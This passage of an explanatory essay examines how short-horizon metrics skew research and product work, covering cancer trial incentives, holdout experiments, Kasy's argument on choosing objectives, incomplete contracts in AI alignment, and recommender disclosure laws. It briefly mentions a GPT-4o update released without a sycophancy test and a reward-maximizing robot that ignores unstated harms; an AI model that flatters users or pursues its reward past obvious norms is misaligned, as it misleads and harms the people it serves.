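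This pattern does not prove that firms neglect slow research, because early-stage cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities and society also prefers treatments that arrive sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore worked out when a firm's incentives would fall faster than the value to society as trials get longer. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug firms normally file before trials begin, so each year of trials uses up a year of protection. Firms may also be too impatient.

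Let T be the length of the trials in years. Society multiplies the value of a drug by δ for each year of delay, which allows for both the time and the risk that a better drug replaces it. The firm multiplies by ηδ, where η is below 1 if the firm is too impatient. If rivals can copy the drug as soon as the patent ends, the firm's protected years are worth this share of the drug's whole useful life:

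(1 − δ)/(1 − ηδ) × (η^T − η^20 × δ^(20 − T))

With δ at 0.95, and η at 0.95 for an impatient firm, the shares are as follows.

| | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient firm, 20-year patent | 58% | 10% |
| Impatient firm, 20-year patent | 36% | 4% |
| Impatient firm, patent that never expires | 44% | 20% |

The last row is the closest to a product team, which has no expiring patent but may face a promotion review in six months. Impatience alone cuts the share by more than half. However, the cancer data cannot separate the effect of impatience from that of patents, so they do not show how large the problem would be in a software company.

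Two comparisons support the view that the delay itself discourages private research. When the survival rate was 10 points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and the number of private trials was lower by a further 4.4%. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all had public funding. The sponsor is unknown for about half of the trials, which would distort the comparison if how often firms reported their sponsorship varied with the survival rate.

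The other comparison concerns surrogates for survival. In leukaemia and other blood cancers, doctors can soon see whether blood counts and bone marrow have returned to normal, and US regulators accept this as evidence that a drug works. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, or 59–78% more after adjustment for the size of the market. Blood cancers with higher survival rates also did not have fewer trials. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers attract research simply because they are easier to treat.

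Budish and colleagues estimate that if trials for other cancers had been as short, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. Valued at $100,000 each, those years are worth $89 billion (95% confidence interval: $7 billion to $172 billion). The estimate includes the benefit to society of getting any result sooner, so it measures more than firms' neglect.

These gains depend on a valid surrogate. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that only a third of the trials it reviewed used overall survival as a primary outcome. It warns that a common substitute, the time patients live before their disease gets worse, is very often not a valid surrogate for survival. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* argues that surrogates may not save much time, because researchers need many completed trials to validate one. It adds that manufacturers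 have probably used surrogates to test drugs on different groups of patients and win a larger initial market. If those patients are at an earlier stage of disease, Budish and colleagues would count the shift as partly a benefit, since too little research is done on such patients.

Someone also has to pay for validation. The US government funded the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Later trials helped validate both as surrogates, and firms used them to win approval for new drugs. No single firm had much reason to fund research that would help its competitors. Similarly, a product team that runs a year-long experiment to check an early measure gives up time and users, while every other team benefits. Companies therefore have good reason to fund such experiments centrally.

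### Rewards for product teams

Suppose a company promotes people for the gains their launches show in two-week tests. A team can build a notification that raises activity by 1% after two weeks and 0.1% after a year, or a better search tool that raises it by 0.2% after two weeks and 0.8% after a year. Even if everyone on the team knows the long-run figures, building the notification is better for their careers.

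The company could hold back part of the reward for a year and base it on a comparison with a holdout group that receives none of the team's launches. This is practical because the comparison measures the launches' combined effect. If ten launches each raise retention by 0.02 percentage points from a base of 50%, detecting one of them takes about 98 million users per group. Detecting their total of 0.2 points takes about 980,000, if the effects are additive. But the total doesn't show which launch worked, and some of the team will have changed jobs by then. The result is also noisy, and in the multitask model the best bonus is smaller for a noisy measure if people dislike risk.

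There is good evidence that holdouts reveal effects that short tests miss, but the case for basing pay on holdout results is still theoretical. The long experiments at Google and Pandora compared versions of a product and did not vary how the companies rewarded the teams that built it.

Guardrail metrics are easier to adopt, but they catch only harms that someone thought to measure and that appear during the test. OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update. At Pandora, a guardrail on listening hours in a two-month test could have let through a change whose eventual harm was three times the harm seen in the test.

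Under a delayed review, each launch is provisional. Six or twelve months later, someone outside the team compares users who have the change with a holdout group and can withdraw the change. Pinterest did something similar when it used longer measurements and found that its penalty on short views was doing harm. This is a single case in which a company looked and found a problem, so it doesn't show how often reviews would be worth the effort.

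Among the remedies, validated early measures have the best evidence of changing what people work on, because Budish and colleagues found more research where regulators accepted such a measure. But product teams can manipulate their measures more easily than drug firms can manipulate a patient's bone marrow, so a company that rewards teams on a surrogate index should keep a holdout to check whether the index still predicts the long-run outcome.

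### Leaving the choice to firms

All of these remedies help a company pursue a long-run goal it has already chosen. Some people think the company should also be the one to choose the goal, because users can leave if they dislike the result.

A firm knows its product, can change a bad objective within weeks, and loses money if its customers go elsewhere. Bing replaced a misleading measure because it wanted people to keep choosing it over its rivals. Competing firms can also try different objectives, while a single rule for all of them would be slower to correct and would suit some users badly. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that ranking by engagement often makes a product better.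 His point supports those who argue that firms should decide alone, though he was not arguing for that himself.

Competition is a stronger safeguard when leaving is easy and the user bears most of the consequences, so it works better for a search engine or a shopping site than for a social network. Someone can switch search engines in seconds, but a student who leaves TikTok can't take their friends along. Many of the students in the TikTok study would have paid for everyone to leave, yet they stayed. Leaving also doesn't help people who never joined. If a feed makes voters more hostile, their opponents are affected even if they don't use the feed.

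### What data cannot decide

Even a perfect forecast of every effect would not determine which effects to prefer. Kasy (2019) argues this in *No Data in the Void* using decision theory, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. To get a recommendation from data, someone must first specify an objective, a set of options, and assumptions about how the data relate to the world. If the objective is people's welfare, they must also decide who counts, how to judge whether each person is better off, and how much weight to give each person's gains.

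Suppose a new ranking on a shopping site saves 900 customers $1 each and costs 100 small sellers $5 each. If every dollar counts equally, the change produces a net gain of $400 ($900 − $500). If a dollar matters twice as much to the sellers, who are poorer, it produces a net loss equivalent to $100 ($900 − $1,000). A larger A/B test would measure the $1 and the $5 more precisely, but it would not determine how much weight each group's dollars should get.

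Every objective assigns weights to people, even if nobody chose those weights deliberately. Total watch time gives someone who watches for three hours three times the weight of someone who watches for one. Revenue weights people by what they spend. Kasy makes the same point about markets, which weight people in proportion to their disposable income, so leaving a decision to the market also means accepting a set of weights.

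Kasy gives the example of an algorithm that matches unemployed people to jobs. An agency might train it to maximize the share of proposed matches that end in employment, while penalizing people who turn a job down. The algorithm could then push people into jobs below their skills, which would lower their wages but raise the agency's success rate. Kasy concludes that the choice of objective belongs in public debate and a democratic process, and should not be left to supposed experts.

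A firm might reply that the public cannot debate every weight in a ranking formula, and that the people affected will often disagree. A majority could also choose an objective that harms a minority. Kasy accepts that majority votes are no substitute for value judgements and wants economists to argue openly for those who are worse off, but it remains unclear who would settle a dispute. Asking users what they want to see does not settle it either. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' own ratings mainly showed readers fewer attacks on their own side.

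A more workable division would let the public decide which harms are unacceptable and which groups need protection, and let engineers choose the weights within those limits. This is all Kasy's argument requires, and it would still prevent a company from claiming that a choice about who gains is a technical result.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield are more concerned with what the objective leaves out than with who writes it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), they compare an AI system's objective to an employment contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not say what should happen in every circumstance, and nearly all contracts are incomplete.

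A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although their contract doesn't mention vases. They know the employer would object and they might have to pay for the damage. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers will always leave something out of the reward, so AI systems need some way to draw on the norms and laws that fill the gaps in human contracts.

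This argument is strong because, unlike guardrails, it doesn't depend on designers foreseeing every harm. A recommender designed to increase watch time would also have to stay within limits that any reasonable person would take for granted, such as not promoting extreme diets to someone with an eating disorder.

Norms are clearer for familiar situations than for new products. Nearly everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't break a vase, but people disagree about how much angry political content a feed should show. A large platform can also change the norms it is supposed to follow, since people who see insults every day may come to think of them as normal. A court can hear both sides before filling a gap in a contract, but users of a recommender rarely get such a hearing and often don't know what objective the system follows.

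### Rules on disclosure and year-long experiments

Athey asked in the same chapter whether governments should regulate algorithms by their outcomes or by the procedures behind them. Recent proposals for recommenders do some of both. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a group of researchers and industry and policy experts, proposes that platforms optimize for "long-term user value". The institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* defines this as outcomes that match people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". In the two-selves model, choosing this objective means siding with the reflective self, a value judgement of the kind Kasy describes.

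The report asks platforms to:

- disclose the sources of the data their recommenders use, the weights in their ranking formulas, and the metrics by which they measure long-term user value
- publish the internal metrics by which they assess the teams that design recommenders
- run holdouts of 12 months or more at all times, publish the aggregate results, and let independent auditors check them
- measure and publish the total harm that recommenders do to groups at particular risk

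Publishing the metrics used to assess teams would be especially informative, because a company can announce one goal and promote people for meeting another. Publishing exact ranking weights is riskier, because writers and advertisers could tailor their posts to the formula. The results of long experiments are harder to exploit this way.

A 12-month holdout would have captured most of the growth in Pandora's advertising effect. Like a shorter A/B test, it would miss a trap such as the one on TikTok. It would also withhold improvements from some users for a year, so a sensible rule would exempt urgent safety fixes.

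Existing law requires less. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, but this doesn't tell users what happened to people after a year of recommendations. Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which took effect on July 1, 2025 (Minnesota Legislature, *325M.30 Citation*), goes further on experiments. Platforms must describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025). They must also report how each version affected users' engagement with content that users consider high or low quality, that matches or goes against their stated preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules. The legislature kept the duty to describe experiments when it amended the section in 2026.

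With a threshold of 1,000 users, the law would cover most tests on a large platform. Researchers could then build an archive like the ones at Netflix and DoorDash and check for themselves whether changes that increase engagement also show people more of what they say they want. They would need standard errors and group sizes to remove shared noise. They would also need a common format, because tens of thousands of separate descriptions a year would be hard to use without one.

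The technology industry opposes the law. Before it passed, the Disruptive Competition Project's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark* criticized its transparency requirements as overbearing and raised constitutional concerns. MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025) reports that NetChoice, a trade association, sued to stop the disclosure rules. NetChoice argues that they violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak and pressuring them to adopt designs the state prefers. The objection has some merit, because a company that must report engagement with "high quality" content will feel pressure to increase it. A rule that required companies to disclose only the results they already use to judge launches would put less pressure on their choice of objective, but it would leave out any harm they had chosen not to measure.

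The Minnesota provision on experiments sets no minimum length for a test, so a platform could publish every result the law requires and still know nothing about effects that take a year to appear. The institute's mandatory holdouts would measure those effects.
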